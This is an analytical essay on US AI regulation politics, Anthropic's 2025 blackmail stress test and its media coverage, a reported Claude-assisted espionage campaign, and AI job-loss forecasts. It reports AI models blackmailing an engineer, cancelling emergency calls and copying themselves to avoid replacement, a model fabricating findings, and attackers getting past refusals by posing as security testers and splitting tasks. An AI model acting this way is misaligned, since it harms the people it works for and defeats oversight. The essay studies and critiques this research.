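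The law required little of Anthropic, its main corporate supporter. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that it made mandatory the practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Companies that do much less can also comply. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, observes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that xAI does so with a bare-bones document describing its safety work only in general terms. The same pattern holds in other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law.

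SB 53 therefore looks more like a mild law that a company can comfortably support than a barrier against start-ups. Anthropic did stand to gain from binding its largest competitors, because a company that already pays for safety programmes benefits when its rivals have to pay for them too. Anthropic said in its endorsement that without the law, labs might face growing incentives to cut back these programmes to compete. A company sincerely concerned about safety would also want its rivals bound, so the endorsement is not enough to establish Anthropic's motives.

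### Sacks's accusation

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. In reply, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as quoted earlier. He added that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He had also opposed Trump's allies over state laws that summer. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The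 Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

Sacks's strongest point is about the number of different laws. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent state requirements cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is plausible for broad laws on chatbots or age verification, but it hardly applies to SB 53, because small companies don't have to meet its main duties.

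The administration also opposed state bills that spared small firms the heaviest duties. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", although its heaviest duties would have applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. The bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author was a Republican, so he is unlikely to have been acting for Anthropic.

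Musk's conduct shows that a person's warnings about AI are a poor guide to their company's lobbying. He told Fox News in 2023 that AI could destroy civilisation, and he supported SB 1047. Yet his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department also sued, and the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a privacy group said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

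### Rival political funds

Companies and their leaders also spent money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a fund that backs candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The fund raised about $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53.

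In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Meta put $65 million into politics and withdrew $25 million of it shortly before the midterm elections, according to a journalist quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Even after that withdrawal, far more of the industry's money went to opponents of strict rules than to supporters. If large AI companies generally expected regulation to entrench them, supporters should have received more. Anthropic's donation is consistent with the charge of regulatory capture, but a company that believed its own warnings would also make such a donation.

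### Bills in Congress

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for an AI law. OpenAI published a blueprint for writing California's, New York's and Illinois's rules into federal law, which it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic released a framework that went further, with mandatory testing, outside evaluation, and ways to stop the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the same day that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

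Since then, much of the argument has been about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. The Trump administration wanted it, and most companies preferred one set of rules to fifty. Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed over a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI objected by letter and preferred an approach closer to Illinois's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

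The most detailed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft of June 2026 would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Bullock thought its federal provisions were the best anyone had proposed, but that the preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. In July they introduced the safety provisions, with narrower preemption, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Act would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits, and the very largest to also hire government-licensed organisations to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

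OpenAI's lobbyists backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to *Washington Examiner* reporting cited by amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Representative Sam Liccardo said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Audits and disclosure probably appeal to both groups because they give outsiders information and leave the company free to release its product.

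Senate negotiators wanted a stronger measure that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with Musk and Huang, signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary measures, while several of them were calling for the industry to slow down. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a federal law should contain.

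### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill included safety testing, public reporting and regular outside evaluation. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws.

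Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic said it took these figures from California law.

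The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in other ways too. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, collected the verdicts of people who had read it. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, but said it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker emergency power to shut models down. It also had no licensing for auditors, whom the labs would choose and pay. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, found that an official seeking to stop a model would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would then have to weigh the harm to the developer. States would apparently lose their own power to suspend a model. Calvin thought the bill would probably leave the public less protected than existing law.

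The draft also fell short of what Anthropic had asked for in public. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) listed four dangers, including AI that automates AI research, and said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. The draft's power to stop a model covered only three dangers. The draft required officials to go to court, which the framework had offered as one of several options.

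Bullock suggested an innocent reason for limiting the government's powers: a president hostile to a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for this fear, because in June the administration had used export controls to force the company's most advanced models off the market for almost three weeks. Bullock noted that the company received no due process. The order also gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to want officials' powers limited, and Mowshowitz concluded that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

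Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption clause to make the states' role clearer, and agreed that the standard for stopping a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that a court could halt both the release of a dangerous model and a lab's internal use of it. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals but considered the bill weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

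The draft is unconvincing as evidence of capture in the strict sense, because weak enforcement would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. It fits much better with a company that wants mild federal rules before someone imposes strict ones. The timing supports this reading, because a Republican Congress friendly to preemption was about to face an election. Anthropic asked for less in private than in public, as OpenAI had done in Brussels four years earlier. Democrats then won both chambers, and in November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

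### Who would bear the cost

Opponents say these laws would burden small companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters respond that the laws apply only above certain size limits. The table shows the main limits.

| Measure | Operations used in training | Size of company or project |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | more than 10²⁶ | training cost above $100 million |
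| SB 53 (law since 2025) | more than 10²⁶ | main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed 2026) | more than 10²⁶ | heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced, 2026) | more than 10²⁶ | over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; licensed assessors only above $5 billion and from $10 billion |
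| Anthropic's framework (2026) | more than 10²⁵ | annual AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

Ordinary start-ups fall far below these limits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also lets officials raise its limits but not lower them, so they could not later extend the duties to smaller firms. For companies that small, the limits are a good answer to the charge.

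Revenue and spending thresholds give less complete protection to a young company with ambitious plans and rich investors. A lab that spends billions on research but has almost no sales would escape the FRONTIER Act's main duties, which apply only to companies above both thresholds. Anthropic's framework would cover that lab because of its spending alone. This could hold back a future competitor, although a lab's lack of sales doesn't make its models any safer. The newsletter amuseonx also warns that the few organisations qualified to assess models may have long queues. A new lab could run out of money while it waited, even if the rules themselves were fair.

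Size limits also do little for open-weight developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or block a dangerous use, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. A duty to be able to shut a model down is therefore much easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to meet than for a company that gives its models away. Wiener amended SB 1047 so that the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, but many open-source advocates still opposed the bill. Meta, the open-weight developer with the most at stake, was then worth more than a trillion dollars.

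## Two Anthropic reports of 2025: the blackmail test and the espionage campaign

Much of what lawmakers know about dangerous behaviour by AI models comes from the companies that build them. In 2025, two reports by Anthropic about its model Claude made news around the world. One described an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer at a made-up company, and Anthropic later published the code so anyone could repeat it. The other described a real spying operation that Anthropic had found in its records, which outsiders had almost no way to examine.

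### The made-up office

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May 2025. It also published a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take Claude offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

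Claude often responded by threatening to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable system with the same values, and more often when they implied that its values differed. When the story offered other ways to avoid replacement, Claude strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The researchers deliberately removed those options, so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement".

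Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of them in ordinary use. It concluded that its worries about Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk. According to the same system card, Anthropic had hired an outside firm, Apollo Research, to test an early version. Apollo advised against using that version, even inside the company, because it found the model so ready to scheme and deceive. Anthropic blamed this largely on a fault that made the early version obey harmful instructions, and believed that further training had mostly fixed the fault.

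### Sixteen models

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study that put 16 models from several companies through similar scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the main results, which come from 100 runs per model, in a blog post of the same name. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave a figure for one more Google model, and iAfrica reported the results for three models that took a modified version of the test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini needed the modified version because they had misunderstood the original instructions.

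| Model | Company | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (modified test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (modified test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (modified test) |

The researchers varied the story to find out what produced the blackmail. Blackmail was most common when the model faced replacement by a system whose goals conflicted with its own. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, Claude's rate fell to 86 percent when replacement was the only threat, and no model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed every threat. In the most extreme scenario, the executive who planned the replacement was trapped in an overheated server room, and the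 model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results canceled the call in more than half of their runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The researchers qualified these numbers, warning that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, that real workplaces offer more alternatives, and that they knew of no case of such behavior outside the laboratory. They called the server-room story "extremely contrived". They also suspected a Chekhov's gun effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must go off later. The emails contained little except the affair and the replacement, so a model trained to produce plausible continuations of text might have used both because they were there.

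Aengus Lynch, one of the authors, wrote in a post that appears in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that he had arrived at the scenario "after iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". If researchers adjust a story until a model misbehaves, a high rate partly reflects their persistence, so Claude's 96 percent in the table is useless as a forecast of how often it would blackmail a real employer. The figures for other companies' models are more surprising because Lynch had tuned the prompts on Claude. He said he was shocked when they worked on the others too.

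### What the coverage left out

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* accurately reports nearly all the conditions in the system card, but its headline gives only one of them. A reader who stops there will think that Claude blackmails people whenever it is told it will be removed. The article quotes "rare and difficult to elicit" in its fourth paragraph, mentions the fictional company several paragraphs later, and reports that Claude had only two options about a dozen paragraphs down.

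Other outlets misreported what the numbers meant. Çelebi (2025) wrote in *Anthropic finds* that "96% of top AI models" had chosen blackmail over shutdown, but 96 percent was the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4 did so. At least three of the 16 models tested resorted to blackmail only rarely. Nolan explained the restricted choices near the top of the article, but wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate at 79 percent, which was true only of the models in the main chart. iAfrica found the much lower rates of other models but wrote that most models had chosen blackmail "despite having potential alternatives", although the researchers had designed the test to remove those alternatives.

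A year later, some coverage presented parts of the fictional test as fact. Siddell (2026) opened the GB News story *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* with a system that had threatened "its human user". That user did not exist, which Siddell only partly acknowledged two paragraphs later by mentioning a fictional company. A few words can prevent this confusion. The headline of Urbain's (2025) AFP story *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, carried by Fortune, is as lurid as the others, but it ends "during stress-testing scenarios".

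The television programme 60 Minutes covered the test in November 2025, interviewing Dario Amodei and several Anthropic researchers. The written version, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, kept the most important caveat, that this was an extreme stress test designed to leave Claude with few options. It omitted Claude's preference for polite pleas and the instruction to think about long-term goals. It also said that "right away, the AI decided to blackmail Kyle", the fictional employee. That may accurately describe a single run, but Lynch had needed hundreds of attempts to write a story that produced the blackmail.

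In the same segment, Joshua Batson, who studies Claude's inner workings at Anthropic, said his team had found patterns of activity that they identified as panic when Claude read about the shutdown. The word "panic" made the test more frightening. CBS also described Claude as having no thoughts or feelings, so a careful viewer could take the word as a label for a pattern in the software, but most viewers probably thought it meant an emotion.

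Anthropic's own staff had also contributed to the alarm earlier, by giving journalists dramatic lines to quote. On the day of the launch, Lynch posted that "we see blackmail across all frontier models - regardless of what goals they're given", and the BBC quoted him before describing the fictional office. The June study included caveats, but it also stated that models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path".

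### Whether the story sold anything

Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls such tales "the best advertising money can't buy" and makes the advertising charge against system cards in general. Its main example dates from 2023, before the blackmail test, when OpenAI described how GPT-4 had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television as proof that AI could manipulate people. OpenAI's account left out that the researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit, had given it a false name and a credit card, and had dealt with the website on its behalf.

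That omission supports the charge against OpenAI. The blackmail test is a weaker example, because Anthropic described the restricted options directly below the 84 percent figure. The context was lost mostly when other people retold the story. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. He told Quanta Magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The system card does report "a few instances" in which Claude copied itself, all in fictional settings. In the example Anthropic printed, researchers let Claude discover that its makers were about to retrain it for the Russian militia Wagner. Anthropic described this evidence as "stretching the limits of plausibility".

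The blackmail story also seems doubtful as marketing. Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time of the 60 Minutes interview, and a company considering letting Claude read its email has good reason to dislike the story. The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 flotation also mentioned blackmail. The June study probably served the company better than the system card did, because it turned an embarrassing result about one product into a finding about the whole industry and showed that Anthropic had investigated the problem. CBS remarked that Anthropic's warnings "haven't stopped the company from gaining customers", but this is not evidence that the warnings attracted those customers.

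### Lessons from a chimp

The most thorough criticism of this research came from staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for serious risks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

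Those experiments began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as his interpreter in the African jungle. But when Terrace recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without knowing it, and that Nim mostly signed for things he wanted until somebody gave them to him. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

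Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes and often have no control condition, a comparison run without the supposed cause. They also lack an agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and they use words such as "pretend" and "willing", which imply that a model has beliefs and desires. The institute's researchers also note that a small community of people who already expect very powerful AI has written most of the papers, which makes wishful interpretation more likely.

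The paper discusses the blackmail study by name. A model that writes a blackmail message in such a story has shown that it is capable of producing one. The study revealed little about the model's propensity to blackmail when nobody has steered it there, because the scenario ruled out other solutions and put heavy pressure on the model. The paper adds that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves at home. It also suggests testing the same conflict of instructions in a dull story, such as one where a model has orders to recommend one dessert but reads that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two.

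The complaint about controls does not fit the blackmail study well, and Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper. The June researchers did run versions without threats, and the blackmail disappeared. For the server-room scenario, they also excluded models that cancelled the emergency call even when the scenario gave them no motive to let the executive die. These comparisons make random error unlikely, but they leave open the more serious objection that the models were following the cues of a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it had written that the situation was real than when it had written that it was a test. This result counts against that objection but does not settle it, because a character in a thriller would also believe that the situation was real.

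Defenders reply that a stress test is supposed to be artificial. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post from the day the study appeared, argues that researchers need to find out which situations produce dangerous behaviour, however unlikely, and that the purpose was never to describe typical behaviour. Anthropic argued much the same to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had attacked the scenario as absurd. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, sided with the company, arguing that developers train their models not to blackmail people and that this training should hold even in a silly story. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doesn't think chatbots have a survival instinct, made a similar point when she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could cause a catastrophe "even if they're just role-playing".

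Both sides can be right, since they are answering different questions. A single successful run shows that safety training can fail, but running one carefully tuned story hundreds of times can't show how often it fails in an ordinary office. The forum post proposed a useful intermediate measure, which is how long it takes skilled people to get a model to misbehave. Lynch's hundreds of prompts suggest that getting a model to misbehave took a good deal of work in the spring of 2025.

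### Repeating the test

Because Anthropic released the code, outsiders could repeat and modify the test. In an informal rerun in 2025, one critic rewrote the story to resemble ordinary business, with a company moving a product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but in about half of them it still tried to obstruct the change, for instance by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems. The critic then deleted an instruction to analyse what the situation implied for the model's ability to pursue its goals. Without that instruction, the model did not obstruct the change in any of ten runs of the rewritten story, but it still attempted blackmail in Anthropic's original story.

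The numbers are small and come from a quick experiment, but they are more informative than most of the published debate. They support the critics, because a single sentence produced much of the trouble, but also Anthropic, because that sentence looks harmless and a real customer could easily write something like it. The system card had warned users to be careful with instructions that encourage a model to take initiative.

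Newer models mostly refuse to blackmail or leak files in these tests. Anthropic told CBS that it had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when it retested the model. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on getting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, a length limit cut off many answers, but the models were refusing in those too.

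This could mean that the models have become safer, or that they have become familiar with this one scenario. It had been public for a year, and developers had strong reasons to train against it. The replication calls for harder and less public scenarios for that reason. Anthropic has since investigated why Claude 4 chose blackmail, and has experimented with training models on documents written for the purpose, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. GB News's headline about science fiction referred to this work.

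*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the study, describes four further failures by leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Robert Kirk, a co-author, works at the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had criticised the earlier research.

### The spying campaign

Anthropic published the second report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November, three days before the 60 Minutes interview. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It had noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts, and informed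 the authorities and affected organisations.

According to Anthropic, the attackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved each major step. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

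Anthropic's most quoted figure is that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. The report gives no formula for this figure, which the company inferred from the number, speed and pattern of the requests. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so its records would not include any weeks they spent planning or building software elsewhere. The figure also depends on what one counts, because a person who picks the target, authorises the break-in and decides which files to take makes nearly all the important decisions while doing a small share of the work.

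The wording of the claim changed as it was repeated, starting in Anthropic's own text. On the same page, the company put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which is a larger claim than one about tactical work. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) then reported that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the "intrusion lifecycle". A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower speed is too fast for a person typing, so it shows that software was sending the requests, but not how much judgement Claude contributed.

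Unlike most advertisements, the report says that the product worked badly. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders could not check

Security researchers soon complained that the report contained almost nothing they could use. Companies that expose a hacking group normally publish technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and files the intruders used. Defenders search their systems for these traces, and other researchers compare them with those of known groups. Anthropic published no indicators, named no victims, and did not explain how it had traced the attackers to the Chinese state.

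Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who objected to the missing indicators. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the attackers' tools, most of which anyone can download. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, asked why the models worked so well for these attackers when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. The report gives a partial answer, that the attackers lied to get past the refusals and also received plenty of nonsense, but it offers no evidence that would let Tentler check this.

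Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". A company can have good reasons to keep such details private. Victims may not want them published, and they could show a hostile group how its accounts were detected. But a company that had exaggerated its report could give the same reasons, and readers have no way to tell the two cases apart.

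Anthropic had more to gain from this report than from the blackmail test. A story about Claude blackmailing its employer gives customers a reason to avoid Claude, while one about Claude helping hackers gives them a reason to buy AI for protection. Anthropic made that case itself near the end of the report, where it asked why anyone should keep releasing models that can do this. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", recommended that security teams start experimenting with AI, and added that its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. The advice may well be sound, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in selling Claude.

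When Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded to the report by demanding urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, repeated the accusation he had made in 2023. He replied to Murphy on X: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He accused them of using dubious studies to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, an outcome that would also have hurt Meta.

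LeCun's reading has some logic. Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded model, so a lawmaker might conclude that downloadable models are more dangerous. But Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion in the report or call for any law. It recommends better defences, stronger safeguards and more sharing of threat information. The report's main example of a dangerous model is also Anthropic's own, which would be a strange choice for a campaign against open models. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) notes that Amodei called for more regulation that week, but he did so in the 60 Minutes interview, not the report, and had been asking for it well before the attack.

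In that interview Amodei also faced the accusation that Anthropic's approach is "safety theater", a show of caution that improves the company's reputation and sales. He answered that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future, and that Anthropic was "calling it as best we can". This is a fair defence of the blackmail test, which critics had already examined in detail and rerun. It doesn't cover the espionage report, because the campaign had already happened, so later events would not settle the matter, and Anthropic had withheld the evidence others needed to verify it.

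Later evidence has mostly shown that such attacks are possible, which is easier to establish than what happened in this one. Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that criminals were using Claude in intrusions, though people were much more closely involved in those. When it announced the November report, Anthropic cited tests in which AI models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months. Models then improved so much further that in 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Malpedia, a threat library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, tagged with 37 of the company's code names for the actors it tracks.

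The new evidence makes the 2025 account more believable than it seemed to Tentler, and weakens the suspicion that no model could do what Anthropic described. It doesn't strengthen the claim that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, or the claim that the Chinese state was behind it, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself and concerns other attacks. A victim's own records or a government's published findings would be a much better check on either claim.

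## Warnings of mass job loss that are also reasons to buy

Warnings of blackmail or extinction help sales only if customers infer from the danger that the product is powerful. A forecast that AI will take over office work appeals to customers more directly, because it describes the work they would buy the product to do. A firm that could replace half of its junior staff with AI has a reason to buy it, even though those staff could lose their jobs.

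### Three forecasts

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He was referring to jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. Axios noted that he had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting Anthropic's technology.

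Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, describes the January forecast as again covering "the next one to five years". If the five years restarted then, the deadline moved to January 2031. The fairest date to hold Amodei to is the original one, because a forecast can never be proved wrong if its deadline is extended every year.

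In May 2026 Dario Amodei sounded more hopeful. Speaking beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. If AI makes legal work cheaper, clients may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that Amodei had either seen new evidence or found the bleak version politically damaging. Neither explanation fits his statement in June that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

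Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, set a much shorter deadline in February 2026. In a Financial Times interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He also expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months, between February and August 2027. The first prediction could come true without the second, because employers might keep paying people to do a task long after AI can match them at it. TechSpot reported that in the same interview Suleyman described the "professional-grade AGI" that Microsoft expected would win it a large share of the business market.

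Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, and most jobs combine many tasks. The headline of Angelo's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026) changed this to "all white-collar work". Even a critical commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) overstated the forecast when business media ran it again in May. It mocked the "AI hype train" but said Suleyman had predicted that AI would completely absorb people's jobs.

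Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening", also from February 2026, has reportedly had more than 80 million views. Shumer runs HyperWrite, which sells an AI writing assistant, and also invests in AI. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America, and urged readers to subscribe to the most advanced AI tools to avoid falling behind. Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that the essay "reads at times like a sales pitch". Shumer told CNBC that he hadn't meant to scare people and wanted them to start experimenting with AI. Most of the subscriptions he recommended would make money for bigger companies than his, but he benefits if people come to believe they cannot work without AI. He had also once announced what he said was the world's best open-source model, but that claim turned out to be wrong.

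### What has happened to jobs

The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. It studied workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. After adjusting for changes at individual firms, it found that their employment had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

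The same economists published new figures in August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. By a simpler measure, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Nearly half of that gap came from growth in the other occupations, where young people's employment had risen by about 10 percent since November 2022, while it had fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed ones. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and the declines were in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers saw no widespread job losses across the whole economy.

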